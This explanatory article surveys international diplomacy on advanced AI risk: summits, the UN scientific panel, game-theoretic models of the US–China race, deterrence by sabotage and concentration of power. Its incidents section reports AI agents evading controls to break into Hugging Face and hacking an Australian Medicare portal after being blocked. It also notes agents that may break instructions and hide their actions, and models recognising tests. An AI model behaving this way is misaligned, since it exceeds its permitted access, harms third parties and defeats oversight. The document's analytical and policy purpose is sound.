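# International diplomacy on advanced AI risk and the concentration of power

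## The problem, the actors and the forums

International diplomacy on advanced AI is governments' attempt to manage the most capable AI systems through agreements with one another, alongside their own laws. Those who favour it do so mainly because AI built in one country can do harm in another, and because a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, control the most capable systems. Governments have held summits on AI since 2023. The matter became more pressing for presidents and prime ministers in 2026 because an American company's AI systems broke into computers outside the company, including a foreign government's.

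### Frontier AI, compute and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as writing software, summarising a contract and planning an experiment. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, come up most often in diplomacy.

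Developers need compute, or computing power, to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips or in operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Compute is very unevenly spread. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, dpa-AFX reported in *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, citing estimates gathered by a United Nations panel. That leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. The figures cover only the largest machines, but they explain why many governments worry about concentration of power, meaning the gathering of economic, political or military power in so few hands that others can no longer check it.

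Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. In 2026, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, so an American document with the phrase in its title may have little to do with superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

Much of the worry concerns AI agents. UN India's *AI explained* describes these as systems that can plan a task, use digital tools and carry out a complex assignment with little human involvement. Unlike ordinary chatbots, agents can take actions as well as answer questions, so they can do things that nobody asked for. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It can be as limited as an agent escaping its restrictions for an afternoon and causing a nuisance or committing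 a crime. Researchers who fear catastrophe have in mind systems that people could not bring back under control.

### The incidents of 2026

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An independent investigation by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

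A smaller case mattered more to diplomats. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to certain information, Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

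The Australian government was angry that OpenAI did not tell it about the breach until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the UN General Assembly, said Australia had conveyed its "extreme concern" to the company's chief executive. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for part of that time, since it identified the breach in a review that it began after the Hugging Face affair. The government still depended on a foreign company to learn that the company's software had entered a government website.

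The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, discussed the Hugging Face case in its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that departs from what the developers wanted), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together in a real system that summer.

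The panel offered two readings of the incident. The mundane one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and the lesson is to build better barriers. The grave one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, in which case better barriers may hold only until agents learn to plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That seems the right conclusion to draw from a single incident that humans stopped.

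### The actors

The governments of the United States and China matter most. Companies based in the two countries make almost all leading general-purpose models, and the governments disagree about whether the technology needs global rules. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, but added that his country would be careful, Arab News reported. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has argued for global governance for years. Despite their disagreement, Washington and Beijing agreed in the week of Trump's speech to open their own dialogue on AI.

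Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to matter in AI. The usual examples are Japan, India, Brazil, South Korea and the members of the European Union. LaForge and Orr (2026) note in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Another call came from Paris in November.

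Poorer countries have a different concern, that they may get no useful AI or get it only on terms set by others. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, said in an interview carried by allAfrica that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they cannot catch up.

The frontier developers are actors in their own right. They know things about their systems that no government knows, and they now speak in diplomatic forums. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026.

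### What governments can agree to, from statements to institutions

The least that governments can do together is issue a joint statement, which records a shared view or intention. It creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it faces embarrassment at most. A dialogue requires slightly more, because officials have to keep meeting, though they need not agree on anything.

An incident channel is an arrangement for governments to tell one another quickly when something has gone wrong. An early example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel is the lowest rung at which a government has to do something it might prefer not to do, which is to admit a failure to a rival. It also needs a rule for when to report. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, but states have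 not agreed on a definition, and the Medicare case shows why the definition matters. Washington would probably not have had to report a break-in that exposed some file names under a rule about harm, but it would have under a rule about unauthorised entry into government systems.

A treaty is a written agreement in which states accept obligations under international law, and in many countries the legislature has to approve it before it takes effect. It is binding, which means that a state that breaks it violates international law, but there is no world police force to make that state comply. The other parties can usually only protest, retaliate, stop meeting their own obligations or, if every state involved has accepted a court's jurisdiction, sue. Much therefore depends on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.

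The top level is the standing institution, a permanent organisation with its own staff, budget and powers. The model people in this debate mention most is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. In October 2026 about 400 scientists asked for a body that would set containment standards for advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

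The order is rough, because a treaty can contain duties too vague to break and a permanent body can lack any power over states. The UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind all members, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. Some widely reported agreements are not between states. In the White House accord of September 2026, for example, six American companies promised the US government that they would take safety measures, with no formal enforcement mechanism.

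### The summits, from Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and catastrophic risk was its main subject. At the Seoul summit in 2024, participants committed to developing tests of what models can do and risk thresholds, which are levels of danger that a model should not pass without further safeguards.

At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the host government gave much of the event over to French AI companies. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a furious opinion piece. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration, but for different reasons. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security.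 The US government had little wish for rules, and Vice President JD Vance had come to argue for building AI faster.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Bengio had not expected it to produce treaties. He argued in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* that international coordination "can be informal" and that summits help informal coordination. This is the best argument for the summit series, though a modest one. Transformer's writer made the case against the series after the Paris summit, arguing that each country gains by putting its own interests first unless all of them accept real obligations, and that polite declarations do not change this.

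Switzerland took over the summit series in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*. The Geneva summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the Swiss delegate in charge.

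The Swiss government said it wanted the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to produce concrete partnerships and common roadmaps that last beyond the event. But to save money, it left a meeting of heads of state and government out of the plans it presented in August 2026, as Blick noted in *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. The budget was about six million francs. Without those leaders, ministers and officials can prepare a serious agreement at the summit but would struggle to conclude one.

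Alongside the summits, Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which is easily confused with the work of the UN panel he co-chairs. The first edition came out in January 2025. The 2026 edition drew on 100 experts and made no policy recommendations. It warned that safety testing before release is becoming harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

### The United Nations panel and the Global Dialogue

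The UN's own work comes from resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution built on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. It created the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to every member state.

The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate from the Philippines. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it may tell governments what the evidence shows about a danger but not to ban anything. Its remit is also limited to the non-military domain. That limit already looks hard to keep, because the panel raised the possibility in its September brief that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security.

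Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. The panel's design is a compromise. Governments choose the members, but the UN does not review or approve their findings.

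The panel, which has 40 members from every region, first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may find, as its *Preliminary Report* page puts it, that it is too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate instructions, and growing evidence that some already do. The panel's first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027.

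The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Tammsaar, who chaired it with Egriselda López of El Salvador, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

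Nothing of that kind happened. The Dialogue produced a summary by its two chairs, which records what they heard and commits nobody to anything. They saw views converging in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network lists in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity to use it.
- Persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries benefit.
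- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The list includes neither loss of control nor any limit on frontier AI. The consultations beforehand help explain why. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, IT-Online reported in *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most of the other groups put safety first. For the majority of the 163 delegations, the pressing problem was having too little AI, and a forum that gives every government an equal seat will reflect that. Anyone who wants to get an agreement on the most dangerous systems through the Dialogue will also have to offer those governments help with building capacity.

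The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will chair the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The panel's next annual report should be ready by then. The Geneva summit opens seven weeks after the session.

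## Why AI risk is said to need agreement between states

Supporters of international agreements on AI think national law cannot protect a country's people from the most dangerous systems, because a country that holds back is still exposed to what other countries build. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, bases this view on three kinds of catastrophic risk from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Weak actors could use it to cause destructive chaos, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and people could lose control to rogue AIs. He concludes that societies will flourish alongside the technology only if they recognise that these risks are global and manage transformative AI as a global public good.

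Reducing one of these risks can make another worse. If developers released their most powerful models to everyone, no government or company could monopolise them, but terrorists would have them too. A single well-guarded national project would keep the models from terrorists but give one government enormous power. An agreement between states appeals partly because it might avoid both outcomes.

### What "global public good" means

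Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. The eradication of smallpox is a standard example of a global public good. A frontier model doesn't qualify, because its developer can refuse to sell access.

Bengio uses the phrase differently, to make a claim about who should decide how the technology develops and for whose benefit. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial stability, he wrote that AGI should be a global public good and that market forces and national competition alone cannot manage it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises one of his talks in nearly the same words.

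AI safety comes closer to what economists mean by a public good. If one country finds a reliable way to keep AI agents under control and publishes it, every country is safer, including those that paid nothing for the research. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay. Gardels titled his account of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford report, treats safety as a collective action problem. A government could share its safety research with rivals and keep its best models to itself without contradicting itself.

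### The argument in four steps

The case for agreement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst harms from AI cross borders.
2. The country that takes the risk keeps most of the gain.
3. No country can protect itself alone.
4. So restraint must be mutual, and states need an agreement to make it so.

The claim that the worst harms cross borders is the easiest of these to accept. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and an engineered virus, whether it infects computers or people, spreads across borders no matter where it was made. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal was a mild example. But many of AI's harms stay within one country, such as those from a biased hiring program or a badly run benefits system. National law can deal with those, so the argument covers only severe harms that cross borders.

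The claim about gains and risks resembles a common argument about pollution. A country that leads in AI gets the profits, the tax revenue and perhaps a military advantage, while people everywhere share the danger. The comparison is imperfect, because a factory's owners can live upstream of the water they pollute, whereas a catastrophe caused by an American model would hit Americans too. Even a selfish government therefore has some reason to be careful. Whether it has enough reason depends on how large its gains are compared with its own share of the risk, which is why so much of this debate uses game theory.

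Bengio argued for the third premise in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), pointing out that people could know how to build safe superintelligence without knowing how to stop others from building a dangerous one. According to a Global News article about his ideas, one country, company or even one person who ignored the rules would be enough to bring the danger back.

If that is literally true, it also counts against treaties, since no treaty between governments binds every person with a computer. Supporters can reply that training a frontier model takes a lot of compute, which is concentrated in the United States and China, so for now governments that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would know where to look. This reply gets weaker as chips improve and developers learn to do more with fewer of them. It also means that an agreement can't replace national law, because each state would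 have to police its own companies. In comments to American government advisers, Bengio asked for national regulation to go ahead while negotiations on an international agreement began.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build the most powerful AI and holding back. The numbers here are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Winning alone is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −3, and sharing the technology is worth 5 to each. A catastrophe is worth −20 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent if both race, 20 per cent if one does and 5 per cent if neither does. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

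If both countries hold back, each has a 95 per cent chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 5 per cent chance of one worth −20, which averages 3.75. A country that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of −20, which averages 4, while its rival averages −6.4. If both race, each averages −5.9.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if one-sided racing carries a 20% risk | Payoff if it carries a 25% risk |
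|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| This country races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both race | −5.9 | −5.9 |
| This country holds back, the rival races | −6.4 | −7.25 |

With a 20 per cent risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3.75) or races (−5.9 rather than −6.4). Both therefore race, and both end up far worse off than if they had held back. A country that races while its rival holds back keeps the gain but shares the risk, so it improves its own position by 0.25 and worsens its rival's by 10.15. A third country that stays out of the race and can only lose from a catastrophe would be at −1 if both held back, −4 if one raced and −8 if both did.

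If the risk from one-sided racing rises to 25 per cent and everything else stays the same, racing alone yields 2.5, which is less than the 3.75 from mutual restraint. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better by holding back too. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing, which yields −5.9, than by holding back, which yields −7.25. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. It is stable for everyone to hunt the stag, and also for everyone to hunt rabbits. Babic and Wong (2026) argue that competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

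The switch happens at a risk of about 20.8 per cent. An agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other would not, while in an assurance game it is enough for each side to trust the other not to cheat.

The worse losing would be, the more a country needs to trust its rival before holding back. At the 25 per cent risk, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 52 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is worth −10 instead of −3, perhaps because the loser expects domination, that threshold rises to 78 per cent. Fear of losing can therefore make enough trust very hard to achieve, though it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

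### Why both sides have to see the same risk

One sceptical government is enough to produce a race. Suppose one government puts the risk from one-sided racing at 25 per cent and the other puts it at 20 per cent. The less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one knows this, so it races too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint.

Agreement about the danger may not be enough either. If both governments privately put the risk at 25 per cent but each thinks the other puts it at 20, each expects the other to race and races first. They need what game theorists call common knowledge: each knows the risk, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This is a strong argument for joint scientific assessments such as those of the UN panel, even when they recommend nothing. A secret intelligence report can convince one president of the risk, but when both governments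 have helped to commission a report and accepted it in public, each also learns what the other believes.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the American think tank RAND, also think that the two countries need common knowledge of the risks, and they have built a more general model of the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, and x is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

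(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with mutual restraint as one stable outcome, when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is the increase in a country's chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. If accelerating raises that chance from 50 to 80 per cent, for example, a country will break ranks only if 30 per cent of the gap between first and second place is worth more than the shared cost.

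The model assumes that both countries see the same drawbacks and benefits, so it doesn't test what happens when they disagree. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even with aligned incentives, the United States and China will cooperate only if they can share information and check each other's commitments.

### Time, and countries that are behind

Real governments don't choose once and for all, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that nobody reaches AGI. While they wait, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI, which are C for a country if both keep to the baseline and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

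((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The second bracket on the left is the one-round game's temptation to race, and p determines its weight. If there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive this round, the temptation has a ninth of its full weight against the returns from patience. At 50 per cent it has full weight. So if patience brings higher returns in the meantime (C is larger than F), restraint is easiest to agree on while AGI seems far away, when governments are unlikely to feel much urgency about it.

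The countries can also adopt what game theorists call a grim trigger, where both hold back until one accelerates and then both race permanently. The threat can deter both from accelerating, but only if each can see what the other is doing. It is a weaker deterrent near the end, since a country about to reach AGI has little to fear from later punishment.

More competitors probably make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Standard investment theory predicts that extreme uncertainty makes investors wait, yet the United States and China have sped up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan argues that they have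 done this because each is trying to pre-empt the other.

A country can sometimes do better by holding back even if its rival does not. Suppose that, in the worked example with the 20 per cent risk, one country is so far ahead that it would win four races out of five. The country behind then has an expected payoff of −8.24 if it races and −6.4 if it holds back, because joining the race doubles the chance of catastrophe and will probably not bring victory. *Pause from behind*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, recommends holding back in some desperate situations but warns that in others it could make things worse. RAND's basic model excludes the possibility that holding back alone is better, because it assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. Still, few governments would want to be safer but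 beaten, so a laggard that believed these numbers would have good reason to ask for an agreement.

### Whether the risk is overstated

Many experts doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. When the other two signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, LeCun publicly disagreed. Bengio replies in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that such disagreement at least signals great uncertainty. The worry also extends beyond a few prominent people. Bengio (2024) cites a survey in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* of nearly 3,000 published machine learning researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

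In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues from this uncertainty for a precautionary principle, that people should act to avoid an extreme harm when they cannot rule it out. The principle only partly supports an agreement between states, because it doesn't determine which harm to guard against. Someone who fears Chinese domination more than rogue AI can also appeal to precaution, and conclude that America should develop AI faster.

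*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model to work out how large the risk would have to be to make the race a stag hunt. In the model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds it alone either wins or dooms everyone, itself included. The race is a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. This threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay regards nine times as a conservative figure.

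That seems reasonable for a population, but perhaps not for the people who would decide. One reader of the essay objected that superintelligence could let people live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A powerful person who believed this might take a gamble that the public would refuse.

The model also leaves out how much racing adds to the danger, which may matter most. In the worked example, suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent whatever anyone does. A country that races alone then gets 8.5, against 3.75 under mutual restraint, so no amount of trust will keep the two countries from racing. Each would still get more from mutual restraint than from mutual racing (3.75 against about 2.3), but only because sharing the technology is worth more than an even chance of winning or losing. Restraint would not make anyone safer. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI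 is dangerous and need only think that careful developers would run nearly the same risk as hasty ones. The survey figures don't settle that question. Time spent on the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is useful only if it can lead to a solution, and when Transformer asked Bengio whether researchers would find one in time, he said "I really don't know".

Still, hurry probably does some harm. The UN panel's milder reading of the Hugging Face case is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, which more time and care can fix.

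### Whether a state can be safe by winning

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley accept that advanced AI is dangerous and conclude that the United States should build it first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a message to President Trump from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, that read "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. On this view, an agreement is also dangerous, because a dictatorship might cheat while a democracy complied.

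The worry about cheating is legitimate, and in the worked example the country that restrains itself alone does worst. But trying to win the race makes sense only if victory is likely, and safe once it comes. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the racers' own assumptions count against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that puts its survival first has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. They also argue that the race raises the risk of losing control of the system, and that even a successful project would threaten liberal democracy. They conclude that the two powers face a problem of trust, and that cooperation is in the interest of both.

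*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that those who want to race underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

A commentary in Lawfare, a site on national security law, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation can help both superpowers reach transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. This is a persuasive answer to the fear of domination, but reaching transformative AI at the same time doesn't make systems that neither country can control any safer. The argument is also less likely to convince a country that believes it is well ahead.

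China may also not be running the same race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the United States is investing in an arms race while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms. It notes that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations and leads in open-source AI models. If Beijing cares more about using AI widely than about reaching AGI first, then in RAND's terms the gap between A and B is small for China, and it would lose less by holding back at the frontier than Americans assume. But robot installations are weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it came to believe superintelligence was close.

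### Whether threats of sabotage can replace agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known proposal for keeping the peace by threats. It calls this approach mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Since every state expects this, each should be deterred from trying.

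The worked example shows why this could work. With a 20 per cent risk, a state gains only 0.25 more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, so any expected penalty above 0.25 removes the incentive to race alone. The penalty could be sabotage or treaty sanctions, and sabotage has the advantage of not requiring an agreement.

But a threat deters only if everyone can tell when it applies. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, argues that states will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight. A government that can't tell when that moment is near has a reason to strike early, possibly with nuclear weapons, and its rival can't know how far it can develop AI without provoking an attack. The nuclear comparison is weak here because an unusually successful training run is harder to recognise than a missile launch. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign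 deterrence* suggests that European states announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds in advance as part of a push for global cooperation. Some ambiguity may discourage a rival from getting too close to a threshold, but the danger of a mistake remains.

Deterrence may also end with states carrying out their threats instead of keeping an uneasy peace. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and finds that both choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth.

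Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose resilience instead. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem harder to disrupt, an idea inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Missiles hidden in submarines, for instance, let each superpower survive a first strike, which removed much of the reason to launch one. A country that could ride out a rival's success would likewise have less need to race. In the worked example with the 25 per cent risk, if the payoff for losing were 0 instead of −3, a country would do at least as well by holding back as by racing, whatever its rival did.

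This is probably the best of the alternatives, because a state can begin without anyone's permission and the preparation is useful even if diplomacy succeeds. But it addresses the fear of a rival better than the risk of rogue AI, since being ready to come second helps little if the winner's system escapes everyone's control. The threat of sabotage applies to large projects that another state can find, and will not deter a terrorist with a stolen model. States that rely on it also have to monitor one another's data centres and share some idea of what is forbidden, which are two of the hardest things to negotiate in a treaty.

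### Whether AI is harder to agree on than earlier weapons

People who want an AI agreement often cite the agreements states have made on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that these precedents are misleading. He compares AI with those weapons on eight dimensions, including strategic value, verification, barriers to entry and the speed of change, and judges that AI is harder to control by agreement. The same model can serve a hospital and an army, so it is hard to ban military use without also restricting civilian use. States gave up some weapons when they had substitutes, and he sees none for advanced AI. States also have both economic and military reasons to build advanced AI, whereas they expected no economic gain from nerve gas.

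Dasdan then constructs a "Tragedy Index", on which coordinating over transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than it was over nuclear weapons or climate change. That number deserves much less weight than the comparison behind it, because the index depends heavily on how each condition is scored, and the work is a preliminary paper by a single author, who says he wrote it with AI assistance. His main test case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons. This is poor evidence of what rivals at peace can agree on, since the two countries were already fighting each other.

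More fundamentally, Dasdan's theory assumes a point that RAND's model leaves open. One of his five conditions for a tragedy is that each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do. This is true in a prisoner's dilemma but not in an assurance game. His claim that entry barriers are low is also hard to reconcile with the cost of frontier AI, although it is fair for older models that anyone can download and run.

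*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, but it looks for other forms of governance, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian applications. Cold War negotiators could count missiles, and a software improvement did not make a missile more capable overnight. An AI agreement that counted only chips would miss progress in software, so its parties would have to keep revising the limits as the technology changed.

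## Concentration of power as a problem for governance

Even if states agreed on limits that kept every AI system under control, someone would still have to decide what those systems were for. Power is concentrated only when others can no longer check those who hold it, so size alone is not enough. An enormous company may still answer to courts, customers and its own staff, and a government with the world's strongest army can lose an election. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies power concentration as a systemic risk of AI, a kind of risk that can arise even when no AI system misbehaves and nobody intends the result.

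### Four situations under one name

People use the phrase for at least four situations, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

When a few firms dominate a market, customers overpay or accept bad terms. Competition authorities know this problem well and can block a merger, make a company open its systems to rivals, or break it up.

A few countries can hold a lead in AI over all others even when the companies inside them compete fiercely. A Brazilian hospital might then get excellent AI at a low price, but a decision in Washington or Beijing could still cut off its access overnight.

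A small group could use AI to seize a state, or to stay in office after losing an election. This risk depends on who commands the AI systems that the army, the police and the ministries use, so a country with ten rival AI companies could be as exposed as a country with one.

Power could also pass to AI systems themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which institutions transfer important decisions to AI, people gradually lose real influence, and the means of getting it back disappear. The paper points out that delegation alone is not a loss of control, since people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the arrangement. For example, an airline that lets software set its fares still controls them if it can override or replace the software.

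Confusing these situations leads to bad remedies. Splitting the largest American developer into five companies would make the market more competitive but would not reduce the American lead over other countries. Putting all of a country's developers under its president would limit the companies' power, but it would also give the president the best available tools for staying in office.

### The lost-checks argument

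The main reason to expect more concentration from AI than from earlier technologies is an argument about who needs whom:

1. Rulers and owners have always needed many other people, such as workers, soldiers, officials and customers.
2. People whom the powerful need can refuse to cooperate, and this limits what the powerful can do.
3. AI could do much of what those people do.
4. Their refusal would then cost the powerful very little, so the check would disappear even if nobody repealed a law.

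The first two steps have many historical precedents. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Officers who might refuse orders can make a plot much less likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 50 officers to obey, and that each decides independently and is 90 per cent likely to obey. The chance that all 50 obey is about half of one per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 40 of the officers, only ten people can still refuse, and the chance that everyone obeys rises to about 35 per cent.

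Real officers do not decide independently. Each tries to guess what the others will do, so political scientists often treat a coup as a coordination game, and plotters hurry to capture the television station. AI systems would be even less independent, because 40 copies of one model will probably all obey or all refuse. If the developer has trained that model to refuse unlawful orders, and the training holds, the plot fails no matter what the ten officers do. Automation could therefore make a coup much easier or much harder, depending on who decides what the model will refuse.

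The third step is the most doubtful. Earlier machines took over some tasks and made people more valuable at others. Partial automation can strengthen a check on power, since a power company that automates everything except repairs depends entirely on its repair crews. The argument works only if AI can also do the last few tasks that people could refuse to do. In an army or a police force, this also requires robots that do not need thousands of human mechanics.

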